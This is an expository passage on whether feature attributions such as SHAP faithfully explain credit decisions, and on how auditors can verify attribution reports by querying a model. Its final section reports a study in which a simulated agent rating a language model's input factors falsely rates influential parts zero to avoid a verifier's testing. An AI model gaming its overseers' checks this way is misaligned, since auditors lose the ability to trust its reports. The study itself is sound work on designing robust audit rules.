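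Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP is enough to answer every question of this kind about a class of models if and only if none of the models contains interactions. With interactions, each attribution mixes a feature's own effect with its shares of joint effects, and the plot no longer separates them. A user with complete lists could still find the effect of card use by comparing the totals for two applicants who differ only in that feature, because efficiency makes each list add up to a score minus a constant. But this uses only the two scores, and someone who had those wouldn't need the attributions. An applicant who receives one list with a refusal can't compare either totals or scores.

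Enouen and Liu suggest a practical check: train an additive model on the same data and see whether it is as accurate as the original. If it is, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it isn't, the original model probably relies on interactions that SHAP obscures. Their results include a table of hourly bicycle rentals, a table for predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, and photographs of 200 bird species:

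| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Additive model | With some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

A purely additive model was clearly worse than the network on all three datasets. On the two tabular datasets, adding a limited number of interactions made it better than the network. On the photographs, even a model that could combine features within three-by-three patches remained far behind the network.

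Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Enouen and Liu state their theorems for conditional Shapley values, which count correlated features as interacting even when they are separate in the formula. They prove that when features are correlated, some additive models fall outside the class in which SHAP always succeeds. One example is the earlier score of 3·D in a population where the postcode flag always equals the delinquency. An additive model matches this score perfectly, but an auditor can't tell from the score's conditional attributions which feature the lender uses.

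The check can also make the attributions unnecessary. If an additive model is just as accurate, the lender can use it instead of the original and read each feature's effect directly from that feature's function. Enouen and Liu favour this approach over explaining a more complicated model.

### High attributions for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a separate criticism of Shapley values, which concerns decisions rather than small changes. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant features are also exactly those that belong to at least one minimal set of features whose values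 could be changed to reverse the decision.

In the running example, relevance depends on where the lender sets the threshold for refusal:

| Refuse at a score of | Minimal sufficient sets | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | D; U and H together | Z |
| 4 or more | U and H together | D, Z |
| 5 or more | U, H and D together | Z |

The delinquency contributes 3 of the applicant's 7 points, but with a threshold of 4 it is irrelevant to the refusal. Both can be true because the attribution explains the score, while relevance concerns the decision. If the lender computed Shapley values for the refusal itself, coded as 1 for refused and 0 for approved, the delinquency would get zero.

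The two can conflict even when the attribution explains the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with four yes-or-no features that works like a system for sending applicants reminders. The system sends a reminder if the application is open and exactly one of three documents is missing. If the application is open and all three documents are there, it sends no reminder. The three documents guarantee this result whether or not the application is open, and they are the only minimal set of features that does so. The documents are therefore relevant, and the application's open status is irrelevant.

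We calculate the Shapley values by assuming that each feature is equally likely to be yes or no and independent of the others. The table shows the probability of a reminder when some documents are known to be present and the rest are unknown.

| Documents known to be there | Status unknown | Known to be open | Effect of knowing the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
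| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the status is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three documents. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each document gets about −0.120. The irrelevant status has the largest attribution in absolute value.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that the status plays no role in producing this result or in changing it. This is their answer to a possible objection that the status has a positive sign, so it counts towards a reminder and not towards the actual result. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features. In 11.65 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign in at least one case.

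If we ignore signs, 61.72 percent of the functions had at least one case in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. This overstates how common the problem is, because each function has 16 cases and needs only one to be counted. The problem occurred in about 10 percent of all cases. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 1,664 of more than a million cases. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that cases like this exist for every number of features from four upwards, but not that they are common in larger models.

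The problem also occurs in trained models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* tested decision trees trained on six small public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. Depending on the dataset, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in 3.1 to 59.4 percent of cases, even with exact Shapley values. The SHAP software, which estimates these values, put the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

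Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". The reminder example supports a narrower conclusion. The value of 0.172 is correct as an average, because learning that an application is open makes a reminder more likely until all three documents are known to be present. That value doesn't help an applicant who asks why no reminder came, but it helps explain how this application differs from a random one.

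The ranking also depends on the reference population. If 90 percent of applications were open, the status would get about 0.034 and each document about −0.124, so the documents would rank first. The status would still get a nonzero value, so changing the reference population reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest instead listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking features by how often they appear, with more weight for smaller sets. In the running example with a refusal threshold of 3, the delinquency would rank first, since it is enough for a refusal on its own. With a threshold of 5, the delinquency, card use and short history would tie. Irrelevant features would always get zero. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method may be impractical for large models.

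## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers also test attributions directly, without relying on axioms. A faithfulness measure is a formula that compares an explanation with the model's responses to changed inputs. Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as described in the first section.

### The main measures

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the case being explained, φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, and R is the set of features given as reasons in the explanation. When the explanation is a list of numbers, R usually contains the few features with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues restate the formulas from the original papers in a similar common notation.

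- Infidelity: E[(Σ φ(i)·I(i) − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]. I is a random change to the input, and the attributions predict how far the score will drop. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.
- Faithfulness correlation: Corr(Σ φ(i) over S, s(x) − s(x without S)). S is a random set of features of a fixed size. The measure checks whether sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops when they take reference values. Higher is better.
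- Comprehensiveness: s(x) − s(x without R). This is the drop in score after removing the named features. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency: s(x) − s(x with only R). This is the drop in score after removing everything except the named features. Lower is better.
- Prediction gap on important features (PGI): E|s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ randomly changes the features in R. Higher is better.
- Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU): the same formula, except that x′ changes only the features outside R. Lower is better.

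In another kind of test, the researcher removes the highest-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model from scratch and checks how much accuracy is lost. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that retraining is meant to stop unfamiliar inputs from distorting the result. But the new model isn't the one the lender uses. If the postcode flag always equals the delinquency, a model retrained without the delinquency can use the flag instead and lose no accuracy. The delinquency would then look unimportant, even if the lender's formula was 3·D.

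### Which reason does each measure favour?

Suppose the lender may name one reason for refusing the applicant who scores 7 under 4·U·H + 3·D. As before, removing a feature means setting it to 0, the approved applicant's value. For the two prediction gaps, assume that each feature allowed to change has a one-half probability of being set to 0.

| Measure | Better if | Name high card use (U) | Name the delinquency (D) | Favours |
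|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 4 | 3 | U |
| Sufficiency | lower | 7 | 4 | D |
| PGI | higher | 2 | 1.5 | U |
| PGU | lower | 3.5 | 3 | D |

Removing U lowers the score by 4 points and removing D lowers it by 3, so U is the better reason by comprehensiveness. But D alone retains 3 of the 7 points while U alone retains none, so D is the better reason by sufficiency. The prediction gaps disagree in the same way.

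If the lender may name two reasons, both results change. Naming U and the short history (H) gives a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 3, while naming U and D gives 7 and 4. Including the delinquency now gives a better comprehensiveness score but a worse sufficiency score. The number of reasons also affects comparisons between attribution methods. The removal scores (4, 4, 3, 0) rank U and H at the top, while the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 0) rank D first. By comprehensiveness, the removal scores are more faithful with one reason and the Shapley values are more faithful with two.

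Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the whole list of numbers, but their verdicts also depend on a setting, namely how many features change at once:

| Measure | Features that change | Removal scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | one at a time | 0 | 2 |
| Infidelity | each with probability one half | 4 | 2 |
| Faithfulness correlation | one at a time | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness correlation | every pair | 0.64 | 0.80 |

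The removal scores exactly predict the effect of changing one feature, but they count the interaction twice when U and H change together. The Shapley values correctly predict the effect of changing both, but are too low for a change to U or H alone.

When each feature changes with a probability of one half, the list with the lowest possible infidelity is 2.4, 2.4, 3.4 and 0.4. Its infidelity is 1.2, lower than that of either earlier list. It gives 0.4 points to the postcode flag (Z), which the formula ignores, so the best list by this measure violates the dummy axiom. Faithfulness correlation has a different weakness, because multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, although the report would then be wrong about the size of every effect.

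Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which a different list ranks first on each of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The model has four features, and its score never falls when a feature is added. The list that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each feature ranked last on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### The faithfulness functional

To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write the measures in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

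Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and each ω is a comparison between the explained case and a changed version of it. Anyone who designs a measure has to make three choices:

- Comparisons (ν): which changed versions of the case to score.
- Assessment (ℓ): what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- Aggregation (A): how to combine the assessments into one number.

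Infidelity compares the case with randomly changed versions of it and averages the negative squared error across them. Comprehensiveness compares the case with a single version that lacks the named features and measures the drop in score. Faithfulness correlation records the predicted and actual drops for each comparison, then calculates the correlation between them instead of taking an average.

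Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Some of the eight test whether the attributions predict changes in the score, some test whether disturbing the named features changes the score, and the rest test whether the named features are enough to maintain it. The form also makes small differences between measures visible. PGI and PGU share a formula, but they change opposite sets of features and count opposite responses as better. In the table above, changing only the comparisons reversed infidelity's result.

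### Is one of the measures correct?

Measures of faithfulness might disagree because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because people share one idea but apply it to different claims, or because the measures estimate the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues defend the second explanation, which fits their view that the concept of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims.

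Shanklin and colleagues argue convincingly that measurement error does not explain the disagreement. Every number in the running example is exact, so better estimates would not bring comprehensiveness and sufficiency into agreement. Their argument that the measures do not reflect rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. They point out that all eight measures evaluate an explanation by the model's scores for the case and its changed versions. But the functional covers only measures that do this, so the agreement is partly a result of their selection. It excludes the rival idea that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features.

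Nothing about this model makes one measure the correct one. Infidelity is a natural candidate because it tests the numbers themselves, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency test only which features rank highest. But infidelity requires choosing which changes to test, and that choice reversed the ranking of the two lists. The formula 4·U·H + 3·D gives no basis for preferring one choice. Removing U lowers the output by 4 points and D alone retains 3, but the model doesn't determine which of these is the real test of a reason.

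The measure still has to test what the provider says its numbers mean. If the provider reports Shapley values, an auditor who can recompute them should do so rather than test for low infidelity on single changes, which the provider never claimed. A provider that chooses its measure after seeing the results can also pick the one that makes its method look best. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report all three choices with their reasons, and try this on credit refusals.

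### Tests with a known right answer

Some researchers avoid choosing a measure by building cases in which they already know which features matter. Usually they design a dataset, train a model on it and compare the attributions with the design. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They trained a network to distinguish two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both correctly, and still did when given only the edge shapes. Given only the centre shapes, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A faithful attribution would therefore have failed a test based on the design.

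Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common of several preset colours in an image by detecting those colours and counting the pixels of each. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network. Every pixel in the coloured patches is equally relevant, and the background is irrelevant. They gave each attribution method a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area it covers. The pass mark was 0.5.

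Integrated Gradients passed the test when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, a common default. Removing patches of the image gave the same pattern. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that fails this test isn't reliable for every network of this kind, but one that passes may still be unreliable for some.

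The test has a right answer that nobody would dispute because the network adds the same amount to a count for each relevant pixel. But if a hand-built network computed 4·U·H + 3·D, people could still disagree about whether to attribute 2 points or 4 to U.

In *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), Alonso Robisco and Carbo, economists at the Bank of Spain, used artificial credit data. One of their datasets had 100,000 observations, 40 features and a default rate of 3 percent. They controlled each feature's importance by setting how far its values overlapped between defaulters and other borrowers, and how much noise, shuffling and missing data it had. They then trained a model with XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees. The model scored 0.95 at telling defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

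SHAP's ranking, based on 20,000 predictions, followed the designed order closely overall. It put the most important feature first, but it put the second most important feature third and the third most important eighth. The full paper, *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (2022), found that SHAP was generally more accurate than permutation importance, particularly for XGBoost, but that the accuracy of both varied with the data and the model.

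The misplaced features are hard to interpret because SHAP may have been wrong, or the trained model may have relied on features other than those the designers intended, as in the shapes experiment. The designed ranking is also debatable because it comes from adding the four settings together. A lender can't use a feature to predict default if its values overlap completely, however clean the data. Yet that feature can get the same total as an informative one with a little overlap, noise, shuffling and missing data.

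### Inputs unlike any real case

Measures that remove or change features can create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The score may then change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the feature is important.

An earlier section considered the formula 103·D − 100·Z in a population where the postcode flag Z always equals the delinquency D, so every real applicant scores 0 or 3. Removing the delinquency while keeping the flag changes a score of 3 to −100, which gives naming the delinquency a comprehensiveness of 103. No applicant has the flag without the delinquency, so this large value measures an effect that doesn't occur in the population.

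Zhang and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can mislead these measures. They built one version of their network that ignored colours it wasn't designed for and another that responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods against the known correct answer, then ranked them again by each of three measures. Insertion restores pixels in order of attribution and tracks how quickly the network's score recovers. Deletion removes pixels in that order and tracks how quickly the score falls. Sensitivity-N is a correlation over random sets of pixels, much like faithfulness correlation. The table shows how well each measure's ranking agreed with the correct one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

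| Measure | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three measures did worse when the network behaved unpredictably, and insertion became almost useless. None of them recovered the correct ranking even when the network behaved predictably. The experiment used only images, so the size of the effect could differ in credit models.

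### Nine tools on real credit data

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation tools on US credit bureau records. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study with professors from Stanford's business school. Five of the seven companies in the wider study supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

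Each of the nine tools listed four features to explain the predicted default risk of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers chose applicants whose risk one model predicted was above 10 percent, the threshold for refusal. The tools explained several models, from a logistic regression with few features to complex models with hundreds.

With no known right answer, Blattner and colleagues used two tests of what they call fidelity, and compared the tools with a random choice of features:

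- Nearest neighbours: they found the real applicant who was most similar on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. Few acceptances suggest that the four features are enough to explain the refusal.
- Perturbation: they changed the named features in a favourable direction, where possible, and measured the change in predicted risk. A large fall suggests that the refusal depended on those features.

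The neighbour test is loosely similar to sufficiency, and the perturbation test to comprehensiveness. The table gives averages for three groups. It includes only the four SHAP tools that listed the features with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk most.

| Features chosen by | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in risk |
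|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, positive values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools were clearly better on both tests, and LIME was little better than chance. On the logistic regression, the tests disagreed. SHAP was better at finding features that refused applicants shared with other refused applicants, while LIME was better at finding features whose improvement lowered the risk. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the same way in the running example.

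The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between SHAP and LIME, because some of LIME's poor showing may come from how people set up the tools. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of their attributions and ignored the sign, so they could name a feature that had helped the applicant. The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign also struggled on the complex models.

In the complex models, changing the features named by even the best tool brought only 15 percent of the applicants below the threshold. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since each has a small effect and the perturbation leaves related features unchanged. The neighbour test uses real people, whose features vary together, so it accounts for these relationships and avoids unrealistic inputs. However, it can't distinguish between features that always match. If the postcode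 flag always equals the delinquency feature, naming either one leads to the same neighbours.

Blattner and colleagues also measured consistency, or how many of the four features two tools had in common. On the logistic regression, pairs of the SHAP tools in the table shared an average of 2.4 features. On the complex models they shared 1.8, while pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Some disagreements were between closely related features, such as two measures of the same kind of debt. When the researchers grouped features by the information they contained, the SHAP tools' overlap on the complex models rose to 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they grouped features by type of loan, but there were only four categories, so tools could easily agree by chance.

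In a separate task, companies suggested changes that could get each applicant accepted within a year. For 25 to 37 percent of applicants, depending on the model, these changes involved none of the features the same company had named as reasons for refusal. A tool can therefore explain refusals well without identifying what an applicant should change.

### Do higher scores make explanations more useful?

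The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, introduced in the first section, compared faithfulness scores with the reactions of people reviewing cases. The cases came from five datasets, only one of which concerned fraud, and five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts. The scores came from versions of deletion and insertion that track the model's certainty as features are removed or restored.

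The table shows three of the eight versions of the Shapley value. The last column gives the odds that reviewers called an explanation clear, relative to the average, which is 1.

| How the version fills in absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
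| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 |

The versions with the best deletion and insertion scores were among the most confusing to reviewers, and the version they found clearest tied for the worst insertion score. This mismatch remained after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience. Better scores also weren't associated with greater confidence.

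This is good evidence against using faithfulness scores to predict what people will find clear. It is weaker evidence on whether the scores measure faithfulness, since an accurate explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing. It also doesn't show that more faithful explanations fail to improve decisions, because no version made decisions more accurate, which left little difference between versions for the scores to predict.

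The explanations were also approximate, because the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly. The best versions agreed with a slower, more careful calculation about the most important feature in 90 percent of cases, and the worst in only 53 percent. Reviewers saw only the four largest attributions, while the deletion and insertion scores depend on the order of all the features.

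## What can an auditor check by querying the model?

Suppose a lender lets an auditor submit any file and read its score, but not see the formula. The lender also hands over its attribution reports and states that the numbers are Shapley values, computed with the marginal value function against a named set of reference cases. The auditor can start with checks that take a few queries and finish by recomputing the attribution.

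### Testing the axioms one at a time

Testing efficiency takes fewer queries than testing any other axiom. With a single reference, the auditor uses two queries to score the applicant and the reference, then compares the difference between their scores with the sum of the attributions. With a reference population, the auditor needs one query for the applicant and one for each reference case, or 51 for a population of 50.

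Suppose the lender declares the approved applicant as the reference but reports 2 for high card use (U), 2 for the short history (H) and 1.5 for the delinquency (D). These add up to 5.5, but the two scores differ by 7. The reported values would be correct if the reference were the earlier population in which half the people had a delinquency, so the lender may have declared the wrong reference. The total can also differ from the score gap because the attribution explains log odds while the query system returns probabilities, or because the report omits small contributions. An auditor should rule out these causes before calling a report false.

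Passing this check is weak evidence, because anyone can invent three numbers and obtain the fourth by subtraction.

To test the dummy axiom, the auditor takes a file, changes only the feature in question and compares the scores before and after. Any difference refutes the claim that the model doesn't use the feature. If the scores match, the auditor has to try again with other values for the remaining features, because the feature may affect the score only in some contexts. In the running example, changing card use makes no difference to the score of anyone with a long history.

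Random trials can never prove that a feature has no effect. If changing the feature would alter the score in a fraction ε of contexts, the chance that n random trials all miss the effect is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when n·ε is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n trials without a change, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the feature affects the score in at most about 3/n of contexts. With 300 such trials, which take 600 queries, the limit is 1 percent. If the lender used the postcode flag (Z) for only one applicant in a thousand, 300 trials would miss it 74 percent of the time.

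A change in the score doesn't refute a zero in an attribution report, however, because a feature's effects can cancel out in the average.

To check symmetry, the auditor compares two queries that differ only in U and H. One sets U to the applicant's value and H to the reference value, and the other does the reverse. In the running example, D and Z can take four combinations of states, so eight queries cover every case. The two scores are equal for every combination, so a report that gives U and H different attributions fails.

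Two features in a real model are rarely interchangeable, but the swap is still useful, because the gap between any two Shapley values is an average of swap differences:

φ(i) − φ(j) = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

The auditor draws S by picking a size from 0 to n − 2, each equally likely, and then picking that many of the other features at random. Under the formula 4·U·H + 2·U·D, swapping U and H changes the refused applicant's score by 2 when S includes the delinquency and by 0 otherwise. S includes it half the time, so the average change is 1, which equals the difference between the Shapley values of 3 for U and 2 for H. This lets an auditor check whether the reason the lender listed first outranks the second without estimating either Shapley value.

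Score queries alone can't test linearity, but a full recomputation makes that test unnecessary for the reports the auditor checks.

### Recomputing the attribution

An exact calculation takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations for each reference case, which is practical when the lender groups its features. Sudjianto and Burakov divide a credit file into six blocks, such as revolving credit and delinquencies, so each reference case takes 64 evaluations. They compare each declined applicant with 50 passing applicants, so each explanation takes 3,200 evaluations. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) includes an exact attribution for 14 factors in a climate model, which took 16,384 evaluations.

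The auditor has to group features into the same blocks as the lender. If the score is 12·U·H·D, each feature's Shapley value is 4, so the values for U and H add up to 8. If the lender treats U and H as one block, that block and delinquency (D) each get 6. Both attributions are exact, but adding up the feature-level values doesn't give the block-level ones.

Beyond about 20 features, the auditor has to estimate the attribution by adding features in random orders. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out how many orders are enough. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1. A feature can then raise it by at most 1 or lower it by at most 1, so its marginal contributions span a range r of 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the chance that the average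 over M random orders is wrong by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Mε²/r²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the risk the auditor is willing to accept, and solving for M gives

M ≥ r²·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689, so M must be at least 7.378/ε². An error of at most 0.05 requires about 2,950 orders, and an error of at most 0.01 requires about 73,800.

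Checking one feature takes two scores per order, one before the feature joins and one after. The auditor can reuse each order for every feature by recording the score at each step. To keep all n errors within the limit at once, the auditor replaces δ with δ/n. The number of orders, M, then grows slowly with n, because M depends on δ only through its logarithm. The table assumes 20 features and a reference case drawn at random from the declared population for each order.

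| Largest error | Orders, one feature | Queries, one feature | Orders, all 20 features | Queries, all 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 740 | 1,480 | 1,340 | 26,700 |
| 0.05 | 2,950 | 5,900 | 5,350 | 107,000 |
| 0.01 | 73,800 | 147,600 | 133,700 | 2.7 million |

The exact calculation for 20 features takes about 1.05 million scores with one reference case, which is fewer than sampling takes to reach an error of 0.01. With 50 reference cases, the exact calculation takes 52 million scores, and sampling takes fewer.

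These figures cover the worst possible model. If the auditor knows that a feature can only raise the score, r is 1, and a quarter as many orders are enough. The normal approximation would require only about 1,540 orders for an error of 0.05, even with the largest possible variance. But Maleki and colleagues point out that this approximation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many orders, and that its error in a finite sample is unknown. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of orders, but only if the score is bounded, so an auditor can't apply it to log odds without first finding limits for them.

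Checking a claim that a feature's Shapley value is zero takes 600 queries instead of 147,600. If the feature has no effect in 300 random orders, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it has an effect in at most 1 percent of all orders. No effect can exceed 1 on this scale, so the auditor can be equally confident that the feature's Shapley value is within 0.01 of zero.

Better estimators reduce the number of queries needed for other features too. Paired sampling, a common technique, scores each coalition together with its complement, the set of features left out. With random orders, the equivalent is using each order and its reverse. In the running example, U comes after H in exactly one of the two, so a single pair gives exactly 2, 2, 3 and 0. A single pair also gives exact values for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli,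 Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps with more complicated models. The Shapley value depends only on the difference in score between each coalition and its complement, and pairing removes the rest of the variation.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on a task with 79 features, using 5,864 queries. The mean squared error was 0.0035 for random orders and 0.000058 for their own method, about 60 times smaller. But an average error over test cases doesn't limit how wrong a single estimate can be. An auditor could use such a method to find suspicious reports, then apply Hoeffding's bound before accusing anyone.

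*Shapley Values* (2025) finds that paired orders give more precise results than paired coalitions for the same number of samples. But a pair of orders takes two queries per feature, while a pair of coalitions takes two in total, so paired coalitions are preferable when queries are limited.

If an auditor with few queries trains a substitute model on the available answers and explains that instead, the explanation may not be faithful to the audited system. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) shows this risk by revisiting an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by The Markup, a news organisation. SHAP usually ranked either Amazon's own brands or product reviews first when applied to The Markup's model, but only the brand mattered in another substitute. The two substitutes were about equally accurate, so accuracy could not show which explanation was faithful to Amazon's system.

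### Which reports to check, and how closely

The auditor should draw cases at random from the full list of applicants who received reports. Cases that the lender picks or the auditor invents may not be typical. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know the platform's data distribution gets biased estimates of how its model behaves. A single invented case can still refute a claim that the model doesn't use a feature, but the auditor needs real cases to estimate how many applicants are affected.

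The 3/n rule applies to reports as well. If 300 randomly chosen reports all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of all the lender's reports would fail. A result from 300 refused applicants doesn't extend to approved ones, so the auditor needs a separate sample for each group of interest.

Each comparison needs a tolerance, which the auditor should set before seeing the results. It has to cover the auditor's sampling error, the lender's sampling error and any rounding. If the auditor's error is at most 0.05, the lender declares an error of 0.02, and rounding to two decimal places adds at most 0.005, the tolerance is 0.075. If the lender doesn't know its own error, the auditor can ask it to rerun the explanation for the same applicant several times and measure how much the attributions vary.

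A tolerance of 0.075 is too loose to check the order of two reasons whose attributions differ by 0.04. To compare two features, an auditor can use the swap average, which estimates the gap between them to within 0.05 in about 2,950 swaps, or 5,900 queries. Estimating each feature separately to within 0.025 would give the same precision for the gap but take about 11,800 orders per feature, or 47,200 queries in all.

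When an auditor checks many reports, some honest ones will fail by chance. At 95 percent confidence per report, up to 15 out of 300 could fail even if the lender made no mistakes. The auditor can recheck each failed report with new random orders and a much smaller δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.05/300 increases the number of orders for one feature from about 2,950 to 7,500, but only the failed reports need the larger number.

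### When explanations speed up an audit

The checks so far only test attributions, but an auditor can also use explanations to decide where to look. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions ever depend on a certain feature. The auditor knows the type of model the provider uses, submits inputs and receives a truthful explanation with each decision.

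An auditor can check whether a linear model uses a feature with one query if the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the closest input that would get a different decision. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so if the counterfactual leaves the postcode unchanged, the postcode's weight is zero.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the list of tests that led to the decision. If the feature the auditor is checking for isn't in the list, the auditor changes the value of one that is, so that the next query follows another branch. The table shows the average number of queries the auditor needed to find that the tree used the feature, which was sex or gender in the income and credit data and the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

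| Data | Depth of tree | With decision paths | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used the feature, so the figures measure how quickly an auditor can find a dependence on it. Confirming that a tree doesn't depend on a feature can require visiting every branch, and the deeper credit tree had 1,030 nodes.

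A third kind of explanation, an anchor, describes a region around the case where inputs get the same decision. Anchors save no queries in the worst case, but in an experiment on the income data, typical anchors let the auditor learn a linear model with less than half as many queries.

These savings depend on honest explanations. If the decisions are correct but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify them too. Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking an anchor's stated precision to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while random testing for effects that occur with frequency Δ takes a number proportional to 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000 and 1/Δ is 100. They conclude that an auditor who suspects dishonesty is better off ignoring the anchors and testing at random.

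None of these explanations is a feature attribution. A list of Shapley values helps the auditor less, because it doesn't show which change would alter the decision. An auditor can use non-zero attributions to choose which features to test first, but it is dangerous to skip the features with zero attribution.

### Why features reported as zero need testing

Auditors who can't test every feature run into a problem if they concentrate on those the report calls important, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's setup, a language model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier replaces some parts, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between the rating and that frequency.

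If the verifier tests parts in proportion to their ratings, it never tests a part rated zero. Even a truthful rating usually gets a small penalty when tested, because a few replacements give only a rough measurement. Rating an influential part zero avoids that penalty. In a simulation of 4,000 cases, an agent that always chose the most rewarding ratings rated 36.9 percent of the parts zero to escape testing. When the chance of a test didn't depend on the rating, all its ratings were truthful.

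A bonus for each tested factor with a positive rating doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then exaggerates factors that have no influence. A minimum testing rate works better:

chance of testing factor j = α·k/n + (1 − α)·k·p(j)/Σp

Here k is the number of tests, n is the number of factors, p(j) is the rating of factor j, and α is the share of tests that the verifier spreads evenly. When α was 10 percent, about 98 percent of the ratings were truthful.

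The necessary share depends on the noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive the value of α above which giving truthful ratings is a better strategy than rating everything zero. With four factors that each change the answer half the time, and three replacements per test, their formula gives 25 percent, so a 10 percent minimum would not be enough. With ten replacements per test, the formula gives about 9 percent.

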